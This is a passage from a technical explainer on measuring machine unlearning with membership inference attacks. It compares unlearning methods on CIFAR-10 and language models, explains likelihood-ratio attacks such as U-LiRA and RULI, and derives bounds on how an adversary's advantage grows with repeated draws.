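Tu and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, for 200 passes through its training data. For each split, they averaged the results of three models to account for randomness in training and unlearning. They took the best result from their four weak attacks.

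They compared eight procedures, including retraining and doing nothing. These are the scores for models trained without differential privacy, with α = 0.1:

| Procedure | How it changes the model | Unlearning Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains from scratch on the retain set | 0.993 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Shrinks parameters that matter mostly to the forget set | 0.888 |
| Fisher forgetting | Adds noise, mainly to parameters that matter little to the retain set | 0.709 |
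| SalUn | Edits the parameters most closely tied to the forget set | 0.689 |
| Negative gradient | Takes training steps that raise the error on the forget set | 0.628 |
| No unlearning | Leaves the model unchanged | 0.587 |
| Final-layer retraining | Resets the last layer and trains it on the retain set | 0.576 |
| Final-layer fine-tuning | Continues training the last layer on the retain set | 0.574 |

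Retraining scored 0.993 instead of 1 because the theorem applies to averages over all possible training runs, and the experiment used only a few. Since advantage cannot be negative, random error can only move retraining's score below 1.

The two final-layer methods did no better than leaving the model alone. This is unsurprising, because both keep every earlier layer, where most of the network's parameters are. Their scores are 0.011 and 0.013 below the score for no unlearning, but these differences are too small to mean much, given that the standard deviation for both methods was 0.054 in a separate experiment with the same α.

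The ranking of the methods is more reliable than their scores. In two further experiments at nominally the same setting, Fisher forgetting scored 0.791 and 0.904, compared with 0.709 in the main results. Selective synaptic dampening scored 0.928 and 0.944. A difference of 0.1 between scores from different experiments is therefore weak evidence that one method forgets better than another. But in all three experiments, selective synaptic dampening came first among the approximate methods, followed by Fisher forgetting and then SalUn. The order was the same for deeper versions of the network with 44, 56 and 110 layers.

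The amount of training data had a large effect on some methods. With a tenth of the data, the negative gradient method scored only 0.124, so an attack testing one photograph at a time had an advantage of almost 0.88. Selective synaptic dampening scored 0.975 in the same experiment. The main experiments used much less data than usual, because the researchers reserved half of it for shadow models and then set aside the forget and test sets. Their ordinary classifier labelled only 66% of images correctly. Training on the full dataset raised this to 85%, and adding altered copies of the images raised it to 91%. The scores might be quite different for a classifier trained in the usual way.

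The score also depends on the type of data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every approximate method scored at least 0.976. Tu and colleagues interpret this as showing that MNIST is easier to unlearn. However, final-layer fine-tuning scored 0.977 there, even though it had performed no better than doing nothing on CIFAR-10. The attacks may have had little to detect, because a model can classify most digits confidently whether or not it trained on them. A score for an MNIST model with no unlearning would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

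### How close the attacks come to the best one

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the score of 0.587 for no unlearning is partly due to weak attacks, and they expect their measure to benefit as attacks improve. The rest of the score may come from training photographs that left no trace that any one-draw attack could find.

The Interclass Confusion test gives a much lower score for doing nothing. The evaluator picks two classes, swaps the labels on half of the images in each, and trains a model on them. The model then unlearns the mislabelled images, and the evaluator measures how often it still confuses the two classes. Tu and colleagues convert the result into a score on which 1 is best. The model scored 0.005 without unlearning and 0.975 after retraining. The retrained model may have fallen short of 1 because even a correctly trained model sometimes mistakes one class for the other. This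 test detected the failure to unlearn far more clearly than Unlearning Quality did, but it relied on planted errors that the model had to memorise. It therefore provides less evidence about photographs with correct labels, which most deletion requests would concern.

The CIFAR-10 scores should be read on a scale from about 0.59 to 0.99. Selective synaptic dampening covers 74% of that range, Fisher forgetting 30% and the negative gradient method only 10%. These percentages reflect only what the four attacks could detect. A better attack might lower the score for no unlearning much more than the score for selective synaptic dampening, which would make dampening look even better. Or it might find traces that dampening had hidden from simple attacks but not removed.

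Tu and colleagues defend the use of existing attacks on the grounds that many of them result from optimisation. Training an attack to tell members from non-members is an approximate search for the supremum, provided the attack is flexible enough to represent every weak adversary of interest. This argument fits their experiments only loosely, because only the shadow-model attack trains a classifier. The other three start from a fixed signal, such as confidence, and at most choose thresholds for it. Taking the best of the four protects against one poor attack, but not against a weakness that they all share.

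## Why attacks judge one point at a time

The four attacks in Tu and colleagues' experiments judge each photograph separately, as do the more powerful attacks that fit a different rule to each one. Researchers have legal, statistical and practical reasons for this, though not all of these reasons apply to unlearning.

### Reasons for the practice

Researchers often use membership inference to test differential privacy. A computation is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the distribution of its outputs, so an attacker who guesses whether one record was in the data tests this condition directly. Definitions of unlearning use the same kind of inequality, and unlearning researchers therefore adopted these one-record attacks, even though the inequality now applies to a whole forget set. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and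 colleagues, 2024), for example, compares models that have unlearned the entire forget set with models retrained without it.

Most of the formal games also concern one point. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* notes that experiments do not match these games, because researchers score their attacks on a whole set of points. Hayes and colleagues, for instance, judged 400 photographs for each model they attacked, 200 from the forget set and 200 that the model had never trained on. Their one-point game does not let the attacker use the other 399 photographs as evidence about the one being judged. The cascading paper proposes a game in which the adversary receives a mixed set and picks out the points it believes were in the training data. This game still differs from the strong adversary's task, because each point in the mixed set has its own status, whereas one hidden bit applies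 to all of the strong adversary's draws.

Deletion law also encourages evaluators to look at points separately. The right to erasure belongs to individuals, and someone who asks a company to unlearn a photograph wants to know whether that photograph was unlearned, not how well unlearning works on average. But for someone who withdraws many points at once, such as a photographer with a large portfolio, an attack that considers them all together would be more useful.

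Judging points together can take a great deal of computation. If each of n points may or may not have been in the training data, there are 2^n possible patterns of membership. That is about a million patterns for 20 points and 1.6 × 10^60 for 200. Gibbs sampling avoids listing them all by revising the guess about each point in turn, given the current guesses about the others. But it usually needs many rounds. The cascading paper calls it "computationally prohibitive" and offers an approximation that needs less computation.

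Most attacks avoid the work of judging points jointly by treating them as independent. This assumption may be reasonable before anyone has queried the model, but not afterwards. Suppose a model is unusually confident on two nearly identical photographs. Training on either one could explain both results, so an attacker who learns that one was in the training data has less reason to think that the other was.

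When every point has its own status, the number of possible patterns is a good reason to attack one point at a time. That reason is weak in the unlearning sample inference game because all the draws come from the same set, so the adversary has only two possibilities to compare, however many points it draws.

### The likelihood-ratio test for one point

For a single point, there is a standard recipe for building a good attack. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, the best way to choose between two fully specified explanations is to compare how probable each makes the observation. "Best" here means that no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues based their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, on this result. If θ stands for the parameters of the model under attack, the ideal attack on one photograph would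 compute

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid Q_1)}{p(\theta \mid Q_0)},$$

where $Q_1$ is the distribution of models trained with the photograph and $Q_0$ is the distribution of models trained without it. A large ratio suggests that the photograph was in the training data.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a network with millions of parameters. LiRA therefore replaces the parameters with a single number, the model's confidence in the photograph's correct label, and uses shadow models to estimate how that number varies. Hayes and colleagues adapted the attack to unlearning by changing $Q_1$ to the distribution of models that trained on the photograph and then unlearned it. Their version, U-LiRA, has five steps:

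1. Train a shadow model on a dataset that includes the photograph, unlearn the photograph, and record the model's confidence p in the correct label.
2. Train another shadow model on the same dataset without the photograph, and record its confidence too.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh datasets, and rescale every confidence to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each of the two groups of rescaled confidences.
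5. Query the model under attack, rescale its confidence in the same way, and check which curve is higher at that value.

The rescaling spreads out confidences that would otherwise crowd together near 1. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. If o is the rescaled confidence of the model under attack, the attack calculates

$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + N(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}.$$

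Here N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Subscript 1 marks the curve for models that unlearned the photograph, and subscript 0 marks the curve for models that never trained on it. The attack assigns the photograph to the forget set if the result is above one half, which happens exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1.

To see why a separate rule for each photograph helps, suppose the shadow models give the following averages for two pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every case:

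| Photograph | Average if unlearned | Average if never used | Threshold that U-LiRA applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual dog | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 (a confidence of 0.82) |
| Typical dog | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 (a confidence of 0.97) |

If the model under attack has a confidence of 0.90 on the unusual dog, U-LiRA gives a 94% probability that the model unlearned it. For the typical dog, the same confidence gives a probability of about 0.5%, because almost any model that had ever trained on that photograph would be more confident. U-LiRA has an advantage of 0.68 on each photograph. A population attack has to use the same threshold for both, and the best threshold gives an average advantage of about 0.34.

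The Neyman–Pearson lemma also holds for many points at once, but the attacker would need to know how the model's outputs on them vary together. For 200 photographs, each explanation requires 200 means, 200 variances and 19,900 covariances, instead of the one mean and one variance needed for a single photograph. An attacker can't reliably estimate that many values from a hundred or so shadow models. The attacker could combine points with a simpler rule, but the test would no longer be optimal.

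### U-LiRA against population attacks

Hayes and colleagues tested U-LiRA in 2024. They trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. From each copy they made 40 unlearned models, choosing a different random forget set of 200 photographs from a single class each time. Half of the resulting 10,240 models were shadow models and half were targets for the attacks. Each of the 5,000 photographs in the class then had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. They unlearned photographs in batches because unlearning each one alone 128 times would have taken 640,000 runs for each unlearning method.

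One experiment compared U-LiRA with the best of several population attacks. The population attack trains a simple classifier on the target model's outputs for half of the forget set and half of the test set, all correctly labelled, and then classifies the remaining photographs. U-LiRA learns only from shadow models, so it lacks this information.

Without unlearning, both attacks were right about 78% of the time. Judged by the population attack, two unlearning methods seemed to solve most of the problem. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to them. ℓ1-sparse unlearning continues training on the retain set with a penalty that drives many parameters towards zero. Against both methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, an advantage of less than 0.10. U-LiRA's advantage was two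 to three times as large, but its accuracy was still below 65%. Both methods therefore made both attacks much less accurate, but they left more information detectable than the population attack suggested.

The attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a population attack, which takes little compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods. It is less useful for deciding whether the chosen method is safe.

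The averages also hide large differences between photographs. Under every method that Hayes and colleagues tested, some photographs became easier to identify after unlearning. Chance also affected the results. When they unlearned the same photograph from 100 models that differed only in the random order of the data, U-LiRA wrongly classified ten of the models as never having trained on it.

Hayes and colleagues also tried U-LiRA on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they wrote to be unlearned, including random strings, invented private facts and false answers. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher except on random strings, where it dropped after two passes of unlearning and then rose again as the model became abnormally bad at predicting them.

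These language-model results do not quite show how well an adversary would do in the unlearning sample inference game. The models that had never trained on the examples had not undergone unlearning either, so U-LiRA could succeed by detecting side effects of the unlearning procedure. In the game, the adversary always attacks an unlearned model, so such side effects would help only if they differed between the forget set and the test set.

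U-LiRA can fail when the data don't fit a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' confidences fell into two clusters, one on either side of those of models never trained on the point. U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time, while a version that fitted the actual shape of the data was right nearly 80% of the time. An unlearning method could therefore look better against U-LiRA just because its confidences have an unusual distribution.

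### Scoring each photograph in the NeurIPS competition

The 1,121 teams in the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in 2023, had to make an age-prediction model unlearn some users' faces. The organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, based the score on tests of individual photographs. They had defined success for the forget set as a whole, using the (ε, δ) condition, but gave two reasons for measuring it one photograph at a time: comparing the full parameters of large models is too difficult, and two methods with the same overall ε can treat individual photographs very differently.

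For each photograph in the forget set, the organisers collected the rescaled confidences of 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones, then tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart. Some rules used one threshold. Others used two and assigned everything between them to the group with the more sharply peaked distribution. The two-threshold rules can detect an unlearning method that gives the right average confidence but too little variation.

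Suppose a rule mistakes a fraction a of the retrained models for unlearned ones, and a fraction b of the unlearned models for retrained ones. The organisers estimated ε as

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}$$

and kept the largest value that any rule produced. With a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and δ = 0, the two logarithms are 1.10 and 1.95, so the estimate is 1.95. The points for a photograph halve with each further step of 0.5 in ε. A photograph with an estimate of 1.95 is three steps above the best range, so it earns an eighth of the maximum.

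The organisers averaged the points over the forget set to get a forgetting score. They multiplied this by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to retraining, once for the retain set and once for the test set. In their later analysis, the entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights, and the accuracy adjustment lowered its score more than any other entry's.

This score is based on distinguishing unlearned models from retrained ones on the same photograph, whereas Unlearning Quality is based on distinguishing forget-set points from test-set points. The competition therefore penalises any change in the model's confidence on a forget-set photograph, even if unlearning causes the same change on photographs the model never trained on.

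Averaging over the forget set can hide individual failures. In a forget set of 1,000 photographs, ten that remain completely exposed can lower the forgetting score by only about 1%, so a method can score well while failing the owners of those ten photographs.

### Attacking the most exposed points

Later researchers made one-point attacks more revealing by choosing the points more carefully. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that random forget sets make unlearning look too safe, because models memorise most ordinary photographs only slightly. They ran LiRA on models that had not undergone unlearning to find 600 photographs that it could identify with high confidence. They then mixed these vulnerable photographs with 600 that were hard for LiRA to identify, unlearned a portion of the mixture, and measured how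 well the attack worked on the vulnerable ones.

Their attack, RULI, also changes two parts of U-LiRA. It replaces the bell curves with curves that follow the shape of the data, and it compares models that unlearned the photograph with models that never trained on it but unlearned other photographs. This is the right comparison for the unlearning sample inference game, since unlearning may shift a model's outputs even on photographs it never trained on. Naderloui and colleagues criticise U-LiRA for using retrained models in this comparison. Hayes and colleagues wrote their algorithm that way, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments the comparison models had unlearned other photographs.

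Naderloui and colleagues ran both attacks on both kinds of target in CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the chosen points. They reported accuracy and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. This true-positive rate is the share of unlearned photographs that an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others.

| Attack | Photographs attacked | Accuracy, SCRUB | True positives, SCRUB | Accuracy, ℓ1-sparse | True positives, ℓ1-sparse |
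|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, one class | 53.75% | 1.13% | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| RULI | Random, one class | 53.32% | 1.7% | 51.73% | 1.37% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 62.8% | 8.6% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable | 65.5% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 1.4% |

The choice of photographs mattered much more than the choice of attack. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA was about nine percentage points more accurate on vulnerable photographs than on random ones, where RULI and U-LiRA performed almost equally well. Against ℓ1-sparse unlearning, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable photographs.

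U-LiRA's results on random photographs are also much closer to chance than Hayes and colleagues' findings would suggest. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack and used about 30 shadow models for each role instead of 128. Their classifiers were at least 88% accurate, compared with 73% for Hayes and colleagues, so they had probably overfitted less. Any of these differences could have weakened U-LiRA, so the table is stronger evidence about the choice of photographs than about which attack is better.

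Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, went further and planted points that a model could learn only by memorising them. They were concerned that a language model's confidence is often as high on an unseen text as on one from its training data, because the texts are so similar. If an attacker cannot tell the two apart even before unlearning, the attack's failure afterwards is weak evidence that the unlearning method worked.

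The U-LiRA+ attack runs U-LiRA on texts with deliberately wrong labels. In the experiments, language models learned to predict a commenter's age group or income level from a comment. A model is unlikely to label an obviously young commenter as old unless it trained on that mistake, so any trace of the mistake after unlearning is easy to attribute to the mislabeled text.

Gradient ascent (the negative gradient method) looked much less effective when tested with the planted, mislabelled texts. Du and colleagues applied it to OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With correctly labelled texts, U-LiRA identified 21.01% of the forget set before unlearning and 1.63% afterwards. With mislabelled texts, U-LiRA+ still identified 17.23% after unlearning, and in some other settings it identified more than 70%.

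Mislabelled texts are an extreme case, and most deletion requests will concern correctly labelled data. The result shows that gradient ascent can leave clear traces of memorised data, but the 17.23% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary texts remain exposed. The same caution applies to RULI's vulnerable photographs, though these occur naturally in the dataset.

All of these attacks are weak adversaries because they make only one draw, but they can differ widely in skill. In Naderloui and colleagues' results for SCRUB on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, a population attack on random photographs was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. RULI was right 57.0% of the time on random photographs. On vulnerable photographs mixed with others, it was right 63.6% of the time, an advantage of about 0.27.

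An evaluator can build the choice of vulnerable points into the game by giving those points larger sensitivity weights. A skilled weak adversary tested with these weights may be more informative than a strong adversary that averages a poor signal over many ordinary photographs.

### What a forget-versus-test comparison leaves out

In the unlearning sample inference game, the sample oracle never returns retained points, so no adversary can measure how unlearning affects those points, however skilled it is and however many draws it makes.

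Hayes and colleagues found that unlearning often makes retained photographs easier to identify as training data. The worst method was NegGrad+, which raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. After NegGrad+, U-LiRA's evidence of membership became stronger for nearly 70% of the retained photographs in the class they studied. A likely cause is that many unlearning methods train further on the retain set, which encourages overfitting. An evaluation that used only the forget and test sets would miss this loss of privacy among people who had not asked for any change.

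Exact retraining may have the same side effect. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applied an existing population attack to CIFAR-10 models before and after retraining without the forget set. The attack correctly identified about 80% of the retained photographs as training data before retraining and more than 90% after. The researchers suggest that a model with fewer points to fit can fit the remaining ones more closely. But these are true-positive rates given without false-positive rates, so part of the increase could come from the attack labeling more photographs as training data whether or not they were. Retraining always has an Unlearning Quality of exactly 1, so if the effect is real, a method can have that score and still expose the people whose data it keeps.

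Unlearning can also damage what the model learned from the retain set. Naderloui and colleagues checked accuracy on vulnerable photographs in this set. A retrained CIFAR-10 model labelled 96% of them correctly, compared with 70% after SCRUB and 45% after ℓ1-sparse unlearning. Accuracy on the whole retain set was still about 98% for SCRUB and 95% for ℓ1-sparse unlearning, so it hardly revealed the problem.

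Finally, a model's outputs may be similar on the forget and test sets but still differ considerably from a retrained model's. Naderloui and colleagues tested for this difference separately by giving the attacker an output from either an unlearned model or a retrained one. Against ℓ1-sparse unlearning, RULI identified which model produced the output 81.1% of the time, but was right only 54.4% of the time when distinguishing unlearned photographs from unused ones. Removing many of a network's parameters probably changes its outputs on both kinds of photograph in similar ways. The attacker therefore learns little about which photographs the developer unlearned, even though the model still differs substantially from a retrained one.

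## How much an adversary gains from more draws

Suppose an unlearned model is highly confident on 55% of the photographs in the forget set and on 50% of those in the test set. One draw is then very weak evidence, and the best attack on this signal has an advantage of only 0.05. A strong adversary can combine the signal across hundreds of photographs. How much it gains depends on the number of draws, the kind of trace the model retains, the size of the forget set, and how well the adversary knows what to expect on unseen data.

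### Bounds for k draws

Fix the model and the two sets, and suppose the attack turns the model's output on each drawn photograph into a score, such as "high confidence" or "low confidence". Let P(x) be the probability of score x when the oracle draws from the forget set, and Q(x) its probability when the oracle draws from the test set. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

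$$\tau = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = 1 - \sum_x \min\{P(x), Q(x)\},$$

where A can be any set of scores. An adversary that answers "forget set" exactly when the score is in A has an advantage of |P(A) − Q(A)|, so τ is the best advantage that one score allows. The sum on the right is the overlap between the distributions. In the example it is 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95, which leaves τ = 0.05.

With k draws the adversary sees a list of k scores. For a fixed model and fixed sets the draws are independent, so the probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its scores. Write τ_k for the total variation distance between the two distributions of lists, which is the best advantage from k draws. Then

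$$1 - (1-\tau^2)^{k/2} \;\le\; \tau_k \;\le\; 1 - (1-\tau)^k.$$

The upper bound holds because the smaller of two products is never less than the product of the smaller factors. The overlap between the lists therefore satisfies

$$1 - \tau_k \;\ge\; \sum_{x_1,\dots,x_k} \prod_{i=1}^k \min\{P(x_i), Q(x_i)\} = (1-\tau)^k.$$

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) starts from an equivalent rule for two draws, under which distances δ and δ′ combine to at most δ + δ′ − δδ′. Two draws with a distance of 0.05 each can therefore give an advantage of at most 0.0975. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the bound for k draws.

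For the lower bound, let B be the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all scores, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so the overlap between the lists is at most B^k. Since P(x)Q(x) is also the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$B^2 \le \sum_x \min\{P(x),Q(x)\} \cdot \sum_x \max\{P(x),Q(x)\} = (1-\tau)(1+\tau) = 1-\tau^2.$$

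Hence 1 − τ_k ≤ B^k ≤ (1 − τ²)^{k/2}, which is the lower bound.

For τ = 0.05, the best advantage is at least 0.12 after 100 draws and at least 0.92 after 2,000. If both values of the secret bit are equally likely, an adversary with an advantage of 0.92 guesses the bit correctly 96% of the time. A method with an Unlearning Quality of 0.95 against weak adversaries could score 0.08 or less against strong ones.

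The lower bound is loose for small k. Up to 40 draws it is below 0.05, the advantage the adversary can get from one draw alone. It is also loose for very faint traces, where a bound from Kontorovich is better. Kontorovich's bound is τ_k ≥ 0.1798 τ√k when τ√k ≤ 1. With τ = 0.001 and 10,000 draws, it guarantees an advantage of 0.018, compared with 0.005 from the simpler formula.

### Fast and slow gains

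The gap between the two bounds is wide because τ does not determine how fast the advantage grows. The 55% and 50% example has τ = 0.05, and so does a model that gives some telltale response to 5% of the forget set and never to the test set. With the telltale model, the adversary only has to see one such response, and k draws produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^k, which equals the upper bound. In the 55% and 50% example, it has to count high-confidence photographs and compare the total with what it expects.

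| Draws | Lower bound | High confidence on 55% against 50% | Telltale response on 5% against 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

To reach an advantage of 0.9, the adversary needs 45 draws in the telltale case and about 1,080 in the slow case. In the slow case, the advantage initially grows like √k because the expected difference in the count grows like k, while the count's random variation grows like √k. According to a lemma in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017), the advantage can't grow more slowly than this for small τ, up to a constant factor.

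Statisticians usually measure the difference in speed with the squared Hellinger distance, H² = 1 − B. When the two errors count equally, the number of draws needed for a reliable guess is known to be proportional to 1/H², up to constant factors. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, describe this result and extend the analysis to unequal error rates, which matter to an attacker who can tolerate few false accusations. H² is about 0.025 for the telltale response and about 0.00125 for the 55% and 50% example, so the telltale response should need roughly a twentieth of the draws.

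Hellinger distance is a less reliable guide when the adversary wants only a small advantage. For a yes-or-no score, with "yes" on a share p of the forget set and q of the test set, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) show in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* that the best advantage is, up to constant factors,

$$\min\left\{1,\; k|p-q|,\; \frac{\sqrt{k}\,|p-q|}{\sqrt{(p+q)(2-p-q)}}\right\}.$$

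When "yes" is common in both sets, the last term is the smallest from the start and the gain grows as √k. When "yes" is rare in both, the middle term applies at first, and each extra draw adds about as much as the first. For the telltale response, this lasts about ten draws.

Most real attacks fall in between. An attack that flags 6% of the forget set and 1% of the test set also has a one-draw advantage of 0.05, and it needs at most 212 draws to reach 0.9. Reporting true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, as Naderloui and colleagues did, therefore gives readers a better idea of what combining draws might achieve than reporting only accuracy.

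The difference can reverse a ranking of unlearning methods. Suppose one method leaves high confidence on 55% of the forget set and 45% of the test set, while a second leaves the telltale response on 5% of the forget set. The second method looks better against weak adversaries, whose advantage is 0.05 against it and 0.10 against the first. After 50 draws, the adversary's advantage is 0.92 against the second method and about 0.52 against the first.

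### Running out of new photographs

The sample oracle draws from a finite set, so photographs start to repeat. With equal weights, 2,000 draws from a forget set of 500 photographs return about 491 different ones. The other 1,500 or so draws are repeats, and querying the same model on the same photograph again gives the adversary no new information about it.

This is consistent with the lower bound, which rises towards 1 as k grows, because the bound applies to an adversary that knows P and Q for the particular sets in play. Such an adversary could succeed even against retraining. If unseen photographs get high confidence half of the time, the share of high-confidence photographs will differ by at least five percentage points between two random sets of 500 in about 12% of splits. An adversary that knew the forget set had the higher share could draw until it was clear which set the photographs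 came from, even though the model had never trained on either set. In the unlearning sample inference game, the adversary does not know the split, and the same difference leads it to the wrong answer when the sets are swapped.

An adversary can realistically know the baseline, which is how often the model is highly confident on unseen photographs in general. Suppose the baseline is 50%, and training followed by unlearning raises each forget-set photograph's chance of high confidence to 55%. The number of photographs with high confidence then averages 250 among 500 test photographs and 275 among 500 forget-set photographs, with a standard deviation of about 11 for each. An adversary that has seen the whole set does best with a cut-off about halfway between these averages, and is right about 87% of the time whether the set is the test set or the forget set. Its advantage is about 0.74, and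 drawing the same photographs again cannot raise it.

With 5,000 photographs in each set, the averages are 2,500 and 2,750 and the standard deviation is about 35, so the advantage from seeing a whole set is nearly 1. With 40 photographs, the size of a small portfolio, the advantage is about 0.25. If the trace in each picture is this faint, a photographer checking a small deletion request would therefore learn little by combining pictures, but an attacker facing a large forget set could learn a great deal.

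An adversary also needs many more draws to see a whole set than the set has members. With equal weights, seeing all of 500 photographs takes about 3,400 draws on average. Unequal sensitivity weights raise that average, because the oracle rarely returns photographs with low weights.

### An uncertain baseline

These figures all assume that the adversary knows the baseline exactly. If it doesn't, it can estimate the baseline by querying the model on its own photographs that the developer never used, but this estimate is subject to chance too. If the adversary uses 500 of its own photographs, the advantage from seeing all 500 in the hidden set falls from 0.74 to about 0.57. If it uses 5,000, the advantage is about 0.71.

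A larger sample does not help if the adversary's photographs are the wrong kind. Photographs from another website may be blurrier than the test set and lower the model's confidence by three percentage points, regardless of what it trained on. An adversary that took its baseline from them would expect 47% instead of 50% and set its cut-off too low. With more draws, the adversary would be more certain of the share it measured but would still misinterpret it.

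Statisticians have studied this problem as robust hypothesis testing. Suresh's *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) gives a test that tolerates small errors in the assumed distributions and needs only a constant factor more samples than the best test for exactly known distributions. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats each hypothesis as a set of possible distributions. If the adversary knows only that the baseline is between 47% and 53%, and that unlearned photographs score five points higher, the forget set's share could be anywhere from 52% to 58%. A share of 52.5% is then consistent with both hypotheses, and no number of draws can guarantee the right answer, although the adversary may still do well if such shares are unlikely.

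### Differences between models

Each play of the game involves one model, so every draw is evidence about that model alone. Some training runs produce models that are more confident than others on everything. Suppose the baseline varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the adversary knows only the average baseline. Even if it measured the share of high-confidence photographs in the hidden set perfectly, it could not tell a slightly raised share from a generally confident model. If the baselines were normally distributed and the gap were five points, its advantage could not exceed about 0.38. The adversary could remove this limit by measuring the baseline on the model under attack, using suitable photographs of its own.

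The trace may also differ between runs, and measuring the baseline does not help with that. Suppose half of the runs leave a gap of 0.10 and the other half leave none. The average one-draw advantage is still 0.05, but the adversary can only guess against a model with no trace, so its overall advantage cannot rise much above 0.5 however large the sets are. The lower bound of 0.92 applies when the model under attack has a τ of 0.05, and an average of 0.05 over many models is not enough.

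Published weak scores are hard to convert into strong ones because they are averages over trained models. In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, selective synaptic dampening scored 0.888 on CIFAR-10, so the best weak attack had an advantage of about 0.11. If every model had a gap of that size and the adversary knew both score distributions, 500 draws would raise the advantage to at least 0.96. If about 11% of models revealed their forget sets completely and the rest revealed nothing, the advantage would stay at 0.11 for any number of draws. Both cases give the same average score, though neither is likely. Reporting the gap for each trained model separately would narrow the range of possible strong scores.

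### Leaks that one draw cannot reveal

A weak advantage of zero does not imply a strong advantage of zero. Take six data points in three pairs, (1, 1′), (2, 2′) and (3, 3′). The forget set takes one point from each pair and always contains an even number of primed points. The test set gets the other three, so its number of primed points is always odd. Four splits are possible, and all are equally likely:

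| Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1′, 2′, 3′ |
| 1, 2′, 3′ | 1′, 2, 3 |
| 1′, 2, 3′ | 1, 2′, 3 |
| 1′, 2′, 3 | 1, 2, 3′ |

Suppose the unlearned model leaks only this rule, so the adversary knows how the split works but not which of the four splits was used. Each point is in two of the four forget sets and two of the four test sets. A single draw therefore returns each of the six points with probability 1/6 whatever the secret bit is, so the weak advantage is zero.

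A second draw does not help. Any two points from different pairs, such as 1 and 2′, appear together in one forget set and one test set. But once the adversary has seen a point from every pair, it only has to count the primed points. If it has drawn 1, 2′ and 3, the count is odd, so the oracle must be drawing from the test set.

The adversary's advantage is therefore the probability that k draws include all three pairs. Each pair is missing with probability (2/3)^k. Adding this up for the three pairs counts the cases with two pairs missing twice, so the correct probability is

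$$1 - 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^k.$$

The chance of drawing all three pairs at least once is 2/9 for three draws and 0.95 for ten. More pairs make the leak harder to find. With 1,000 pairs and the same rule, an adversary learns nothing about the bit from any 999 draws, so an evaluator who tested attacks with ten or a hundred draws would see no sign of a problem.

This does not contradict the upper bound of 1 − (1 − τ)^k, which is zero for every k when τ = 0, because that bound requires independent draws. Here the draws are independent only for someone who knows the split. For that person the forget and test sets share no points, so τ is 1 and the bound allows any advantage. The adversary does not know the split, so for it the draws depend on each other. After it has seen 1 and 2, the point from the third pair must be 3 if the oracle is using the forget set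 and 3′ if it is using the test set.

The example is contrived. A neural network is very unlikely to leak whether a count is even while leaking nothing about any single point. The formal game also allows every split of the right sizes, not just four. For the example to work in that game, an unlearning method would have to publish a suitable pairing for whichever split it received, which would require access to the test set. The example shows that no general formula can turn a weak score into a limit on the strong one, but it gives no reason to expect hidden leaks like this in practice.

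A more plausible leak has the same structure. Unlearning might undershoot in some training runs, which makes high confidence more common than usual on the forget set, and overshoot in others, which makes it less common. Suppose 50% of test photographs get high confidence, while the share for the forget set is 55% in half of the runs and 45% in the other half. Across runs, a single forget-set photograph gets high confidence half of the time, just like a test photograph. If nothing else about the model reveals which kind it is, this signal gives a weak adversary no advantage.

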